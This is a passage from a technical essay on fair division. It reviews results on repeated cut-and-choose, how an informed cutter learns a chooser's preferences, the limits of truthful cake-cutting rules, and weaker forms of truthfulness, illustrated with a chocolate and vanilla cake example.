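How much S can still learn from a chooser who may lie depends on how much the chooser is willing to give up. Brânzei and colleagues measure this by the chooser's regret, the total it loses over $T$ rounds by not always taking its preferred piece. They assume that this regret grows no faster than $T^\alpha$ for some $0 \le \alpha < 1$, so a larger $\alpha$ lets the chooser lie more.

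If S knows $\alpha$, it can keep its regret to $O(T^{(1+\alpha)/2}\log T)$. S divides the interval under search into six parts that it values equally, cuts many times at each of the five points between them, and goes by H's majority answer at each point. H loses more from a lie the further the cut is from H's midpoint, so it can't lie often about distant points without losing too much. At most one of the five majorities can be false, and only at a point next to the midpoint. S therefore keeps the part where the answers switch from right to left and the part on each side of it, then repeats the process on this half of the interval.

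No strategy can improve the exponent. If $\alpha$ is 1/2 and there are 10,000 rounds, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, a chooser who gives up 100 in total can make S lose 1,000. This loss is real but averages only 0.1 per round, and S's average payoff still approaches its Stackelberg value as the number of rounds grows.

When S doesn't know $\alpha$, the best regret it can guarantee in general is of order $T/\log T$. Its average loss per round then shrinks like $1/\log T$, so to halve that loss S must square the number of rounds, for example from a thousand to a million. Any strategy designed to learn much faster can fail completely against some chooser.

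The proof of this compares two choosers. One is honest, and its midpoint is where the left piece is worth 2/3 to S. The other imitates the honest one, but its midpoint is further right, where the left piece is worth 5/6 to S. Cuts between the two midpoints would expose the imitation, but against the honest chooser they would leave S with less than 1/3. A cutter that wants to do well quickly against the honest chooser makes too few of these cuts to use up the imitator's budget. Against the imitator, it therefore settles for 2/3 when it could have had 5/6, and loses 1/6 in every round.

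H therefore gains if S can't tell how strategic H is. This may be hard to keep up against a party that predicts H well, since that party may also predict how long H will persist with a pretence that loses H value. These results also assume that every part of the cake is worth at least some minimum to both parties. If H cares almost nothing about a stretch beside its midpoint, H can misrepresent the midpoint by the whole length of that stretch and lose almost nothing. Brânzei and colleagues construct a case in which S then loses at least on the order of $T/\log T$ whatever it does.

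### More cuts, a bigger prize and a harder search

With one cut, S needs to learn only one number, H's midpoint. A second cut can raise S's Stackelberg value a great deal, as it does on the cake where H prefers the middle and S prefers the ends. But S must find out which central slices are worth half to H, and can't work that out from the midpoint alone.

For two cuts, Brânzei and Phillips adapt an old idea in which a knife moves slowly along the cake. For each left edge of a slice, some right edge makes the slice worth exactly half the cake to H. S tries many left edges, finds the matching right edge for each by binary search, and keeps using the pair that leaves S the most. If H is myopic, S's regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

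With three or more cuts, S learns how H values every part of the cake. S uses a thin slice next to H's midpoint as a reference. It replaces this slice in one half of the cake with another slice, and H prefers the altered half exactly when the new slice is worth more to H than the reference. For any fixed number of cuts, this method keeps S's regret to about $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

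Brânzei and Phillips also prove that S can't do much better. In their construction, H's density along one stretch is 1.5, except in a narrow spot where it is 2 on the left and 1 on the right. The whole spot is worth the same to H as if its density were 1.5 throughout, so S notices it only if a cut lands inside. The spot could be in about $\sqrt T$ places, and S loses a substantial amount with each wrong guess. If S doesn't look, it forgoes a small gain in all $T$ rounds. Either way, S loses about $\sqrt T$ in total.

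| What S may do | H always takes the better piece | H's lying budget is $T^\alpha$ and S knows $\alpha$ | S doesn't know $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | $\log T$ | $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ | $T/\log T$ |
| Two cuts | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$ | $T/\log T$ |
| Three or more, fixed in number | $\sqrt T$ | between $T^{(2+\alpha)/3}$ and $T^{(3+\alpha)/4}$ | $T/\log T$ |
| Any partition | at least $T/\log^2 T$ | at least $T/\log^2 T$ | at least $T/\log^2 T$ |

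The table gives the order of S's regret, without constants or, where a power of $T$ dominates, logarithms. The last row holds for a cutter that doesn't randomise. The proof is for a myopic chooser, who is the easiest to learn from.

To get that last result, Brânzei and Phillips construct an H whose tastes vary across an endless series of ever narrower pairs of slices. In each pair, H values one slice at density 2 and the other at 2/3, with no pattern as to which. The density-2 slices are together worth half the cake to H but make up only a quarter of its length. A cutter that values the cake evenly could hand over just those slices and keep 0.75, compared with roughly 0.6 if it made one cut. But to get the extra 0.15, S would need to know which slice has density 2 in every one of the infinitely many pairs, and it learns from each round only which of two pieces H took.

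This gives H limited protection, because regret of order $T/\log^2 T$ means an average loss per round of order $1/\log^2 T$, which shrinks as the rounds go by. It is not known whether S's true loss is larger, perhaps even proportional to $T$. S can also ignore the finest partitions and settle for what it can earn with two or three cuts. It learns much faster if it can ask H what slices are worth and H answers truthfully. Brânzei and Phillips show that about $1/\varepsilon$ questions are then enough to bring S within $\varepsilon$ of its Stackelberg value for any fixed number of cuts from two upwards. With a single cut, two questions are enough.

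### Holding the cutter to half

H can stop S from profiting if H gives up its own chance of getting more than half. Brânzei and colleagues describe a strategy for the chooser that keeps both sides' averages close to 1/2 whatever the cutter does.

H mentally divides the cake into $\sqrt T$ intervals that are worth the same to H, and alternates between taking the left and right piece separately within each interval. If S cuts in a given interval twice, H takes the left piece once and the right piece once. The two cuts are close together, so the two pieces add up to nearly a whole cake. If H alternated without using intervals, S would cut at the far left whenever it was H's turn to take the left piece, and H would get nothing on those turns.

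Over $T$ rounds H averages at least $1/2-1/\sqrt T$. S averages at most

$$\frac12+\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\delta}+2\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt T}$$

where $\delta$ is the lowest density either party places on any part of the cake. On the chocolate and vanilla cake $\delta$ is 0.6 and $\Delta$ is 1.4. With 10,000 rounds H gets at least 0.49 and S at most 0.532. With 100 rounds the formula allows S 0.817, more than its Stackelberg value, so the bound is no help in a short relationship.

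A simpler strategy for H is to toss a coin each round and take the left piece on heads. Both sides then expect exactly half, wherever S cuts. Brânzei and colleagues prescribe this for the version in which H chooses before seeing the cut, but the expected shares are the same when H sees it. H needs the coin when the cut is hidden, because if S could predict H's choice, it could cut at one end and leave H nothing.

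Neither method gives H more than honest choosing would. With a coin flip, H gets half only on average, and neither side gets any of the surplus. Brânzei and colleagues liken such play to spiteful bidding in auctions, where a buyer dislikes other bidders doing too well. They call the outcome equitable because both sides do equally well, but a cut at 0.5 would be just as equitable and give each side 0.7.

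The coin could be more useful to H as a threat. If S cuts right beside H's midpoint, the two pieces are worth almost the same to H. H therefore loses almost nothing by tossing a coin, while S's expected share drops from about 0.785 to 0.5. H could announce that it will choose honestly if the cut is at 0.5 or further right, and toss a coin otherwise. S would then do better to comply, getting 0.7 a round. But H doesn't know S's valuation, so it might demand too much. If it demanded a cut at 0.7, S would get only 0.42 by complying and would prefer the coin toss. H would also have to carry out the threat when S tested it.

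When H is the cutter, the corresponding defence is far more complicated. It relies on David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem. H doesn't know what S values, so for every type of chooser S might be, it tracks the average value that type would have received from S's actual choices. H wants all these averages to end up at or below 1/2. In each round, it weights each type whose average is above 1/2 by the size of the excess, then cuts where the left and right pieces are worth the same to the weighted group. Whichever piece S takes, the group gets only half the value in that round, so the excess in the averages shrinks over time. Such a cut always exists, since the left piece is worth nothing to the group when H cuts at 0 and everything when H cuts at 1.

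Blackwell's method handles finitely many types. S's valuation could be any of infinitely many, so Brânzei and colleagues use an endless list of approximations, to which they add H's own valuation. This keeps H's average after $t$ rounds above $1/2-4/\sqrt{t-1}$. The limit on S is much weaker:

$$\frac12+\frac{5\Delta+11}{\ln(2t/5)}$$

For the cake in the running example, this falls below S's Stackelberg value only after more than $10^{27}$ rounds. The strategy may work faster than the proof shows, but no person could keep the records it requires. H can always cut at its own midpoint instead and be sure of 0.5, which leaves S with 0.786.

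Average payoffs can also settle at 1/2 without either side intending it. Brânzei and colleagues show that this happens when both sides move at the same time and each plays the best reply to the other's past moves, a learning rule called fictitious play. This result assumes that both sides follow that simple rule, but S could use a more sophisticated one.

### Protocols that make the past uninformative

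One can also change the rule so that H's earlier choices don't show for certain what it will choose next. H could then keep choosing honestly. Tamuz and colleagues imagine a chooser who meets a different cutter each day, who can see the chooser's earlier choices. If the chooser took the left half yesterday, a cutter who prefers the right half can make the same cut today, knowing that the chooser will take the left half again.

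A protocol is non-exploitable if the cutter can never be sure which piece a myopic chooser will take. After any history of cuts and choices, at least one valuation consistent with that history must lead the chooser to take the left piece, and at least one other must lead it to take the right. Unrestricted cut-and-choose fails this test on the second day, because the cutter can repeat the first day's cut.

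Their remedy is to have the protocol make some of the cuts. In the version for an ordinary one-dimensional cake, the protocol makes one forced cut a day, at 0.5 on the first day. The cutter must then cut each of the two resulting segments once, and the chooser takes either the first and third of the four slices or the second and fourth. After each day, some interval lies inside every piece the chooser has taken so far, and the protocol makes the next forced cut in the middle of it. The chooser might place nearly all its value on that interval, on either side of the new cut, so the cutter can't be sure from past choices what the chooser will take next.

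Tamuz and colleagues assume that cutters judge a division by its worst outcome. Such a cutter will only offer two pieces that it values equally, so it gets exactly half every day, and the chooser gets at least half by taking the better piece. H doesn't need to flip a coin, fake a midpoint or know what S is thinking.

The protection depends on that assumption about the cutter, and S has little reason to be so cautious. Suppose S already has a good idea of H's tastes on the first day. It can cut at 0.36 in the left segment and at 0.501 in the right one. The first and third slices are then the chocolate up to 0.36 and a sliver of vanilla, worth 0.505 to H. If H takes them, S keeps 0.783, almost exactly what it would get with a free cut. S can imitate any single cut by making one of its two cuts right beside the forced cut, and could even run the binary search this way. It can't be certain of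 H's choice, since in principle H might place most of its value on a strip a thousandth of the cake wide, but S would hardly expect that of a person. Tamuz and colleagues leave cutters like S, which have partial prior knowledge, to later work.

Denying S the surplus also doesn't give it to H. A cautious S that faces a forced cut at 0.5 may cut at 0.25 and 0.75. Each piece then contains half of each flavour, so it is worth 0.5 to both parties. Under plain cut-and-choose, a cautious S would have cut at 0.643 and left H with a piece worth 0.786.

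Someone has to place the forced cuts and keep the record they depend on, and H has to be able to compare the bundles. H can manage two bundles of two slices. But if the schedule of forced cuts is fixed in advance, Tamuz and colleagues prove that any constant number of cuts a day is too few over a long enough period. Their fixed schedule for $n$ days makes $n$ forced cuts every day, so over 30 days H would face 62 slices each day, sorted into two bundles of 31. A two-dimensional cake needs only three cuts a day under a fixed schedule. With at least as many dimensions as days, one cut a day is enough, because each new cut can be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

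## What truthful rules can and cannot deliver

Under a truthful rule, S can know everything about H's tastes and still have no use for that knowledge when it writes its report. For each report H could submit, the pieces S could get by varying its own report form a menu. The rule is truthful for S if an honest report gets S its favourite piece from every such menu. Knowing H's tastes may let S predict the menu, but an honest report already gets it the best piece there.

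The midpoint rule fails this test. When H reports 0.357, S's menu contains every right-hand piece that starts between 0.357 and 0.679. An honest report gets S the piece that starts at 0.5, worth 0.7, but the menu also includes pieces worth almost 0.786.

### Six cases that defeat every deterministic rule

In 2010 Chen, Lai, Parkes and Procaccia asked whether a rule without randomness could be both truthful and proportional. Bu and colleagues proved that none can, even when there are only two parties who each place some value on every part of the cake, and even when the rule may throw cake away.

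The proof assumes such a rule exists and applies it to six pairs of reports, working out what it must do in each case from what it did in earlier ones. The table gives each party's density on each quarter of the cake, A to D. The parties are called 1 and 2 because either could be H. Their totals are not scaled to 1, and ε is a tiny positive number.

| Case | Party 1's density on A, B, C, D | Party 2's density on A, B, C, D | Party 1 must get | Party 2 must get |
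|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A and B | C and D |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and B | C and D |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and C | B and D |
| 4 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and C | B and D |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1−ε, ε, 1, 1 | A and B | C and D |
| 6 | 1, ε, 2ε, ε | 1−ε, ε, 1, 1 | almost all of A | about half of A |

In case 1, both parties value the cake evenly, so each gets half its length. AB is party 1's half and CD is party 2's, wherever they lie on the cake. In case 2, party 2 cares almost only about CD. It could get CD by claiming to value the cake evenly, as in case 1, so a truthful rule must also give it CD when it reports honestly. It can't get more, because party 1 still needs half the length.

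In case 3, party 1 leans towards CD as well. The rule can't give party 1 more than half the length, or party 1 in case 2 would gain by reporting its case 3 tastes. Within that limit, the only way to give both parties half their value is to give each half of AB and half of CD. Let A and C be the quarters that party 1 gets.

In case 4, A and C become party 1's two favourite quarters. It could get them by reporting as in case 3, so it must get them. In case 5, party 2 could get CD by reporting as in case 2, and no other half of the cake is worth more to it, so it keeps CD.

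Case 6 pairs party 1 from case 4 with party 2 from case 5. Party 1 could get A and B by claiming even tastes, so it must get nearly all of A. Party 2 can't get more than about half of CD, because otherwise party 2 in case 4 would gain by reporting the tastes party 2 has here. Half of CD is worth 1/4 to party 2, out of a total of 3/4, so it needs another 1/8 to reach its fair share. Only A can supply that, and party 2 would need about half of A, but party 1 must get nearly all of it.

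Bu and colleagues show that no truthful deterministic rule can guarantee each party even 97.4% of a proportional share, which is 48.7% of the cake when there are two parties. They leave open whether a much lower guarantee, such as 40%, is possible.

The tastes in the later cases follow the exact boundaries of the pieces the rule allocated earlier. A person's tastes would rarely do this. The theorem covers every possible valuation, however intricate, so a designer who knows something about the cake may still find a way around it.

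### Rules that ask questions in turn

A rule that asks for values and cuts step by step faces harsher limits. Bu and colleagues cite a result by Kurokawa, Lai and Procaccia that no such rule can be truthful and envy-free and also finish within a bounded number of questions. *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, by Brânzei and Miltersen, shows that even without a fairness requirement, if two parties value every part of the cake, a truthful deterministic rule of this kind always gives the whole cake to the same party. With three or more parties, at least one gets nothing. Under one such rule, one person cuts the cake into equal halves, a second chooses a half, and a third gets the other. The first person has no reason to lie because she never gets any cake.

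*Computational Fair Division* (Brânzei, 2015) gives the proof. Every cut comes from a party's answer, and the proof reduces the problem to rules that depend on what the pieces are worth but not on where the cuts fall. Suppose such a rule sometimes gives both parties something. The same sequence of answers could then come from parties whose cuts lie elsewhere, so that party 1's piece covers almost the entire cake. If party 2 would respond to party 1's false first answer with answers that lead to this division, party 1 gains by lying.

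Truthfulness requires honesty to be the best reply to anything the other side might do, even something as foolish as party 2 playing along and giving away nearly everything. Because the argument relies on foolish play, the theorem doesn't show that a self-interested S would profit from every truthful rule. The theorem also doesn't hold if the rule can measure the cake itself. As Brânzei points out, a rule that gives the left half to one party and the right half to the other is truthful, and neither party is a dictator.

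In *Cake Cutting*, Bei, Chen and colleagues find similar trouble when the parties report their whole valuations but one of them reports first, in public. Suppose party 1 values only one half of the cake, the half it would get if both parties claimed to value the cake evenly. Party 2 places density 1 on that half and 0.5 on the rest. If both report honestly, party 2 needs at least a quarter of party 1's half to reach its fair share, so party 1 gets at most 75% of what it values. But if party 2 plans to claim even tastes whenever party 1 does, and to be honest otherwise, party 1 can get 100% by falsely claiming even tastes.

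Party 2 hurts itself here too, because its response to the lie leaves it with a third of the value instead of at least half. The honest party 1 loses surplus but keeps its guaranteed share. Sealed reports would prevent such conditional replies with almost no added burden, but the impossibility result still holds for simultaneous reports.

### Whole pieces and whole goods

If each party must get a single connected piece, as with land or a block of time, a truthful rule can guarantee even less. Bu and colleagues cite a proof by Menon and Larson that no truthful rule can be even approximately proportional in this case. An exception is possible if the rule's designer knows enough about the parties in advance.

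Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents*, find that a truthful, envy-free and efficient rule for two connected pieces exists if and only if the parties' possible midpoints take at most two values. If there are exactly two, the only such rules are versions of cut-and-choose in which one party divides at its own midpoint.

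Suppose everyone knows that midpoints can only be 0.357 or 0.643, and that S is the divider. If S reports 0.643, it gets the piece to the right, worth 0.5 to S. If it reports 0.357, it gets the piece to the left, worth 0.214. Neither report gets S the piece it would like, which is everything to the right of 0.357. S therefore reports its true midpoint, 0.643, and H gets 0.786. If H is the divider, H gets 0.5 and S gets 0.786.

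This fails once a third midpoint, say 0.5, is possible, and few real groups have only two. Bhattacharya and Khare work out what each pair of reports implies for the next, until they reach a pair where a party with the lowest midpoint gains by claiming the middle one.

Truthful rules do worst with goods that nobody can split. The usual fairness standard for such goods is the maximin share, the most a person can secure by sorting the goods into two piles and getting the worse one. Cut-and-choose gives both parties at least that much. According to *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026), Amanatidis and co-authors proved that a truthful deterministic rule that hands out all $m$ goods can't guarantee both parties more than a fraction of order $1/m$ of their maximin shares.

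A trivial rule, in which one party picks a single good and the other gets the rest, does about as well as this bound allows. With ten goods of equal value, the first party gets one good, though its maximin share is five. Bu and colleagues cite Garg and Psomas's proof that the only truthful and Pareto efficient rule for indivisible goods, even with randomness, lets the parties take whatever they want in a fixed order, so the first takes everything if both want everything.

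### Simple tastes

Chen and her co-authors had already found a truthful, envy-free and efficient rule for piecewise uniform valuations, in which each party wants only some parts of the cake and values wanted parts of the same length equally. The rule works for any number of parties, but it has to discard parts that nobody claims.

Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong (2018), in *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal*, point out that one can't throw away land between hostile neighbours, and give a two-party rule that hands out the whole cake. One party starts eating at the left end and the other at the right. Both eat at the same speed and skip parts they haven't claimed. If one runs out of claimed cake, the other continues to where the first stopped. Each then gets the parts the other skipped.

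A party doesn't gain by lying about which cake it wants. Claiming cake it doesn't want wastes its eating time. If it hides cake it does want, it loses that cake to the other side and gains only enough time to eat the same amount elsewhere.

Both parties get at least half of what they want, but who gets the surplus can depend on which end each starts from. Suppose H wants only the left half of the cake and S wants all of it. If H starts on the left, they meet in the middle and H gets everything it wants. If H starts on the right, it skips the unwanted right half and meets S a quarter of the way from the left end. H then gets half of what it wants, while S gets three quarters of the cake. Bei and colleagues prove that no truthful, envy-free rule that hands out the whole cake can treat the two parties identically.

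The rule may also fail people whose tastes are less simple. On the chocolate and vanilla cake, H values the vanilla at 0.3 but can't report that on a form that only lets H list the parts it wants. Suppose H claims just the chocolate and starts from the right, while S claims everything. H gets half the chocolate, worth 0.35, and S gets 0.85. H receives less than its guaranteed share because it couldn't report its real valuation.

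Bu and colleagues give another positive result, for cases where everyone's density rises in the same direction. Their example is advertising slots on a web page, where a higher place is worth more to every advertiser, though by different amounts. With two parties, the first divides the cake wherever its density changes and gets the half of each segment nearer the less valuable end of the cake. Since its density is constant within each segment, these halves are worth exactly half the cake to it. The second party gets the other halves. If the first party hides one of its changes in density, its share contains more of the less valuable cake. It therefore does best to be honest, and any surplus goes to the second party. A strong S would be no danger to H as the first party, but the result doesn't cover the chocolate and vanilla cake, because H's density falls from left to right and S's rises.

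### Drawing lots for equal pieces

A rule that uses randomness can again cover all valuations. *Truthful Fair Division* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2010) describes a rule that finds two pieces, each worth exactly half to both parties according to their reports. A theorem by the statistician Jerzy Neyman guarantees that such pieces exist. The rule then draws lots to decide who gets which piece.

A party's expected share is half the cake's value to that party, whatever it reports, because it is equally likely to get either piece and the two make up the whole cake. If H reports honestly, both pieces are worth 0.5 to H, so H faces no risk. In the running example, each piece could contain half the chocolate and half the vanilla.

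Suppose S claims a midpoint of 0.357, the same as H's, and the rule cuts there. S then gets either 0.786 or 0.214, depending on the draw, and H gets 0.5 in both cases. S still averages 0.5, so the claim only adds risk. But if S could predict the draw, it could always arrange to get the 0.786. Bu and colleagues object to such rules partly because a trustworthy source of randomness is hard to find, and a party like S makes that problem more serious.

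Neyman's theorem gives no method for finding the pieces. Brânzei gives a version that works by asking the parties questions and comes within any chosen margin ε of equal halves. With two parties and ε set to 0.01, each has to mark about 400 places on the cake. The marking requires no strategy, but it is tedious for a person.

A second rule by Mossel and Tamuz recovers some of the surplus. It first draws a complete division at random, without using the reports. If both parties report that their proposed pieces are worth more than half the total, the division stands. Otherwise the rule uses the lottery between equal pieces. A party that lies to block a good proposal gives up its own gain, and one that lies to let a bad proposal through gets less than half.

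A toy version picks one of two proposals with equal probability. The first gives H the chocolate and S the vanilla, and the second does the reverse. Both parties accept the first and refuse the second, so each gets 0.7 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.6. An honest H never gets less than 0.5, whatever S reports. But if S could choose the proposal, it would offer H a piece worth barely more than half, as an informed cutter does.

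Mossel and Tamuz also show why chance is necessary here. Suppose a deterministic rule gave both parties half when their reports matched and more than half whenever they differed. Suppose also that when both report a certain valuation, party 1 gets a piece $C$. If party 1 actually values nothing outside $C$, it can get everything it wants by falsely reporting that valuation. A truthful rule would therefore have to give it all of $C$ for an honest report too. But then party 2 gets only half, even though the reports now differ and it should get more.

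### Discarding cake to keep reports honest

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel use waste instead of chance. Their partial allocation rule, described in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012), applies to divisible goods that are uniform and fixed in advance, so treat each flavour as one good. The rule first finds the division that maximises the product of the parties' reported values. Each party then gets only a fraction of its share of that division, and the rule discards the rest. For H the fraction is

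$$f_H=\frac{\text{S's reported value when H takes part}}{\text{S's reported value when S has the goods to itself}}$$

and S's fraction uses H's values in the same way. A party that grabs more leaves less for the other, which lowers the fraction it may keep.

With honest reports, H's share is the chocolate and S's is the vanilla, each worth 0.7. Each party keeps 0.7 of its share and ends up with 0.49, and the rule discards 30% of the cake. If S reports 69 points on chocolate and 31 on vanilla, the lie that worked so well under Adjusted Winner, the value of its share before the reduction rises to 0.783. But the fraction it keeps falls to 0.507, so it ends up with 0.397, less than it gets by reporting honestly.

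S's lie also shrinks H's share and H's fraction, and H loses more than S does, dropping from 0.49 to 0.254. A truthful rule makes lies unprofitable for the liar, but they may still harm the other side. S would lose about 0.09 by lying, so the danger comes from malice or error.

H can do badly even when nobody lies. If S and H have the same tastes, each gets half the value in the first stage and keeps half of that, ending with 0.25. Bu and colleagues state that, in general, each party keeps at least $1/e$, about 37%, of what it would get in the undiminished division. With two parties, the formula above leaves each with at least half.

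### Picking from a fixed menu

A truthful rule can avoid waste if neither party's menu depends on the other's report. Guo and Conitzer studied rules for fixed goods in which each party in turn picks from a fixed menu. For this cake, one tray could hold half the chocolate and half the vanilla, and a second tray the other halves. H picks any half of the first tray, measured by length, and S picks any half of the second in the same way. Both choices are sealed, and each party also gets what the other leaves.

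H picks the chocolate from the first tray and S picks the vanilla from the second. Each leaves what the other wants, so both get 0.7. Knowing about H doesn't help S, because S picks from the same menu whatever H likes.

The trays also protect H's guaranteed share. Let $b$ be H's value for the best half of the whole cake, measured by length. H gets $b/2$ from the first tray. Even if S takes the half H values most from the second tray, H gets the remaining $(1-b)/2$, for a total of 0.5.

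This rule uses no randomness and is truthful and proportional. It doesn't contradict Bu and colleagues' theorem, because everyone knows in advance where each flavour begins and ends. When the goods are fixed like this, halving each of them is also truthful and proportional. On a general cake, the boundaries of the uniform stretches come from the parties' reports, so a party can lie about them. Bei and colleagues give this as the reason the positive results for fixed goods don't carry over to cakes.

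A rule could cut a general cake into a thousand thin strips and put alternate strips on the two trays. Anyone whose tastes change in only a few places would value the trays almost equally, so H's guarantee would be only slightly below 0.5. The guarantee would fail if H liked only strips on S's tray and those strips filled no more than half of it, because S could take them all. The theorem covers tastes such as these, which follow the rule's own cuts.

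A coin toss makes the trays unnecessary. The winner picks any half of the whole cake by length, and the loser gets the rest. The winner's options are fixed and the loser has no say, so neither can gain by lying, however the coin lands. With the cake in the running example, H would take the chocolate and S would take the vanilla, so each gets 0.7 whoever wins.

On any cake, H gets $b$ if it wins the toss and at least $1-b$ if it loses. Its expected share is therefore at least

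$$\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(1-b)=\tfrac12$$

After the toss, H may have less than that. If S also prefers chocolate and wins, H is left with the vanilla, worth 0.3.

The impossibility theorem still stands, because it concerns rules without chance. Once the coin has landed, the coin rule is still truthful but not proportional, so H isn't guaranteed a proportional share. The lottery between equal pieces always gives a division that is proportional by the reports, but S could gain by lying if it knew the result of the draw.

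The risk from the coin matters less over many divisions. If H and S both value the chocolate at 0.7, H gets 0.7 or 0.3 each time, and H's average over 100 tosses will usually be within 0.04 of 0.5.

### The price of honest reports

The table compares the rules on the cake from the running example. The fourth column gives the least an honest H can receive, whatever S reports and however any draw turns out.

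| Rule | H gets | S gets | H's minimum | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose, S cuts knowing H's tastes | 0.500 | 0.786 | 0.5 | no |
| Half of each flavour to each party | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | yes |
| Lottery between equal pieces | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | on average |
| Random proposal, two options | 0.600 on average | 0.600 on average | 0.5 | on average |
| Partial allocation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.25 | yes |
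| Coin toss for first pick | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.3 | yes |
| One pick each from two trays | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.5 | yes |

An equal split and the lottery both give H exactly what it would get from an informed cutter. S gets 0.286 less, and none of that goes to H. If H cares only about its own share, it has no reason to insist on either rule, and S has good reason to resist both. Partial allocation is slightly worse for H than exploited cut-and-choose and has a much lower minimum.

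A truthful rule saves H the effort of guessing S's tastes or misleading S over many rounds. H can simply report honestly, provided it believes the rule is truthful. Whether people behave as if they believe this is a separate, empirical question. Weaker forms of truthfulness would relax the limits set by some of the theorems, but would leave S a few ways to gain by lying.

The two trays look like the best option for H here, partly because H and S like opposite flavours equally strongly. Suppose S valued the chocolate at 0.9 and the vanilla at 0.1, while H kept its tastes. Both would then pick chocolate, and each would get half of each flavour, worth 0.5 to each. If H instead took all the vanilla and 29% of the chocolate, H would still get 0.5, but S would get 0.643. An informed S would get that division by cutting the cake at 0.357.

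No redesign could avoid this kind of loss in every case. Bei and colleagues cite proofs by Schummer and by Aziz and Ye that no truthful rule is both proportional and Pareto efficient when valuations are constant on each of several stretches of cake, as both parties' are here. Bu and colleagues give a rule that is truthful and envy-free when all densities rise in the same direction, but they show that even then, no truthful and efficient rule can guarantee everyone any fixed fraction of a proportional share, however small.

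## Weaker forms of truthfulness against a manipulator with few limits

No deterministic rule can be both truthful and proportional on every cake, so designers use weaker forms of truthfulness. Most of these allow profitable lies but aim to make them risky, or hard for the liar to notice or compute. Each form protects H only if S has the limit it relies on. An honest H still gets at least 0.5 under any proportional rule, so on a cake these weaker forms matter mainly for the surplus above that.

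### Lies that might backfire

Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler proposed that a rule should give no party a way to lie that "assuredly" does better than honesty. For every lie, the other side must have at least one possible report that would leave the liar no better off than if they had been honest.

Bu and colleagues show that every proportional rule passes this test. If H has exactly S's tastes and reports them, the rule gives H at least half by that shared valuation, so no lie can get S more than half, and honesty would have got S half anyway. The midpoint rule and Adjusted Winner therefore both pass, although S can take about 0.785 under either. Chen and her co-authors called this a "strikingly weak notion of truthfulness". It deters S from lying only while S can't rule out that H has the same tastes, and S can rule that out as soon as it learns that H prefers chocolate.

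Bu and colleagues propose a stronger condition, risk-averse truthfulness, under which any lie that can help the liar must also be able to hurt it. In a stricter version, any lie that can help must also be able to leave the liar with less than a proportional share. Cut-and-choose meets even the stricter version. If S cuts at 0.36 instead of 0.643, it gets 0.784 when H's midpoint is to the left of the cut but only 0.216 when it is to the right. A cautious S that knows nothing about H will cut honestly.

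To see what knowledge does to this, let $K$ be the set of valuations that S thinks H might have. A false report $f_S'$ is risky for S only if

$$V_S(M_S(f_S',f_H))<V_S(M_S(f_S,f_H))\quad\text{for some } f_H\in K$$

The definition takes $K$ to be all possible valuations. Once S knows that H's midpoint is 0.357, only valuations with that midpoint remain in $K$, and a cut at 0.36 gives S 0.784 against all of them. Brams, Jones and Klamler's condition fails for the same reason, because S now has a lie that is certain to do better than the truth. S can be as cautious as before and still lie, since the truth guarantees it 0.5 and the lie guarantees it 0.784. Knowing only that H prefers chocolate would be enough, since a cut at 0.5 is then safe too.

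Some lies are safe even for a party that knows nothing about the others' values. Brams, Jones and Klamler's equitability procedure gives each party one connected piece and chooses the cuts so that all parties report the same value for their own pieces. Brams, Jones and Klamler claimed that a liar under this procedure risks getting less than a proportional share, but Bu and colleagues found a counterexample. With two parties, someone who values the whole cake evenly can report a value density of 1.5 on the first quarter, 0.5 on the second and 1 on the rest. Any connected piece worth half by this report is truly worth at least half. If the other party wants only the left half of the cake, the lie moves the cut from 0.333 to 0.3 and raises the liar's share from 0.667 to 0.7.

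Bu and colleagues also designed a rule that meets the stricter condition for any number of parties. With two parties, it divides the cake wherever either one reports a change in density, halves each stretch, and alternates who gets the left half. An honest party gets exactly 0.5. Suppose H values the cake evenly, while S values the left half at 0.7 and is first in line for a left half. If S hides its change in density, the rule treats the whole cake as one stretch and gives S the left half. S can be sure this will work only because it knows that H reports no changes. The lie doesn't harm H, who still gets 0.5, but H would have received no surplus even if S had been honest.

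### Lies that are not obvious

In 2020, the economists Troyan and Morrill defined a profitable lie as obvious if its best possible result is better than the best possible result of honesty, or if its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. A rule is non-obviously manipulable if it allows no obvious lies.

Cut-and-choose fails this test because an honest cutter always gets exactly 0.5, so any cut that might bring more has a better best case. One rule that passes cuts at the further right of the two marked midpoints and gives the left piece to the party whose mark is further left. This is the two-party mirror image of the moving-knife procedure, which Bu and colleagues show to be non-obviously manipulable when everyone reports at once. If H's mark is close to the right end, S gets nearly the whole cake whether it is honest or not, so no lie has a better best case. Honesty also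 guarantees S 0.5, and no lie guarantees more.

In the running cake example, S gets 0.5 if it marks honestly and 0.784 if it marks 0.36. Troyan and Morrill's definition doesn't count this manipulation as obvious, because H's midpoint might have been 0.37, and S would then have got 0.222. But S knows that H's midpoint is 0.357, so it doesn't face that risk.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio (2025), in *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences*, justify the definition by arguing that people often miss opportunities to manipulate because they know little about what others will do or find the problem too hard to think through. Someone who compares only best and worst cases will overlook many profitable lies. But S can calculate what it would get from each lie against this particular H.

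Ortega and Segal-Halevi proved that the moving-knife procedure becomes obviously manipulable when the parties answer questions one after another, and they designed a variant that avoids this.

The weaker requirement does let designers guarantee more. For indivisible goods, Bu and colleagues cite a result by Psomas and Verma that a rule can be non-obviously manipulable, Pareto efficient and envy-free up to one good (EF1). EF1 means that any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the other party's bundle. No fully truthful rule can be both Pareto efficient and EF1.

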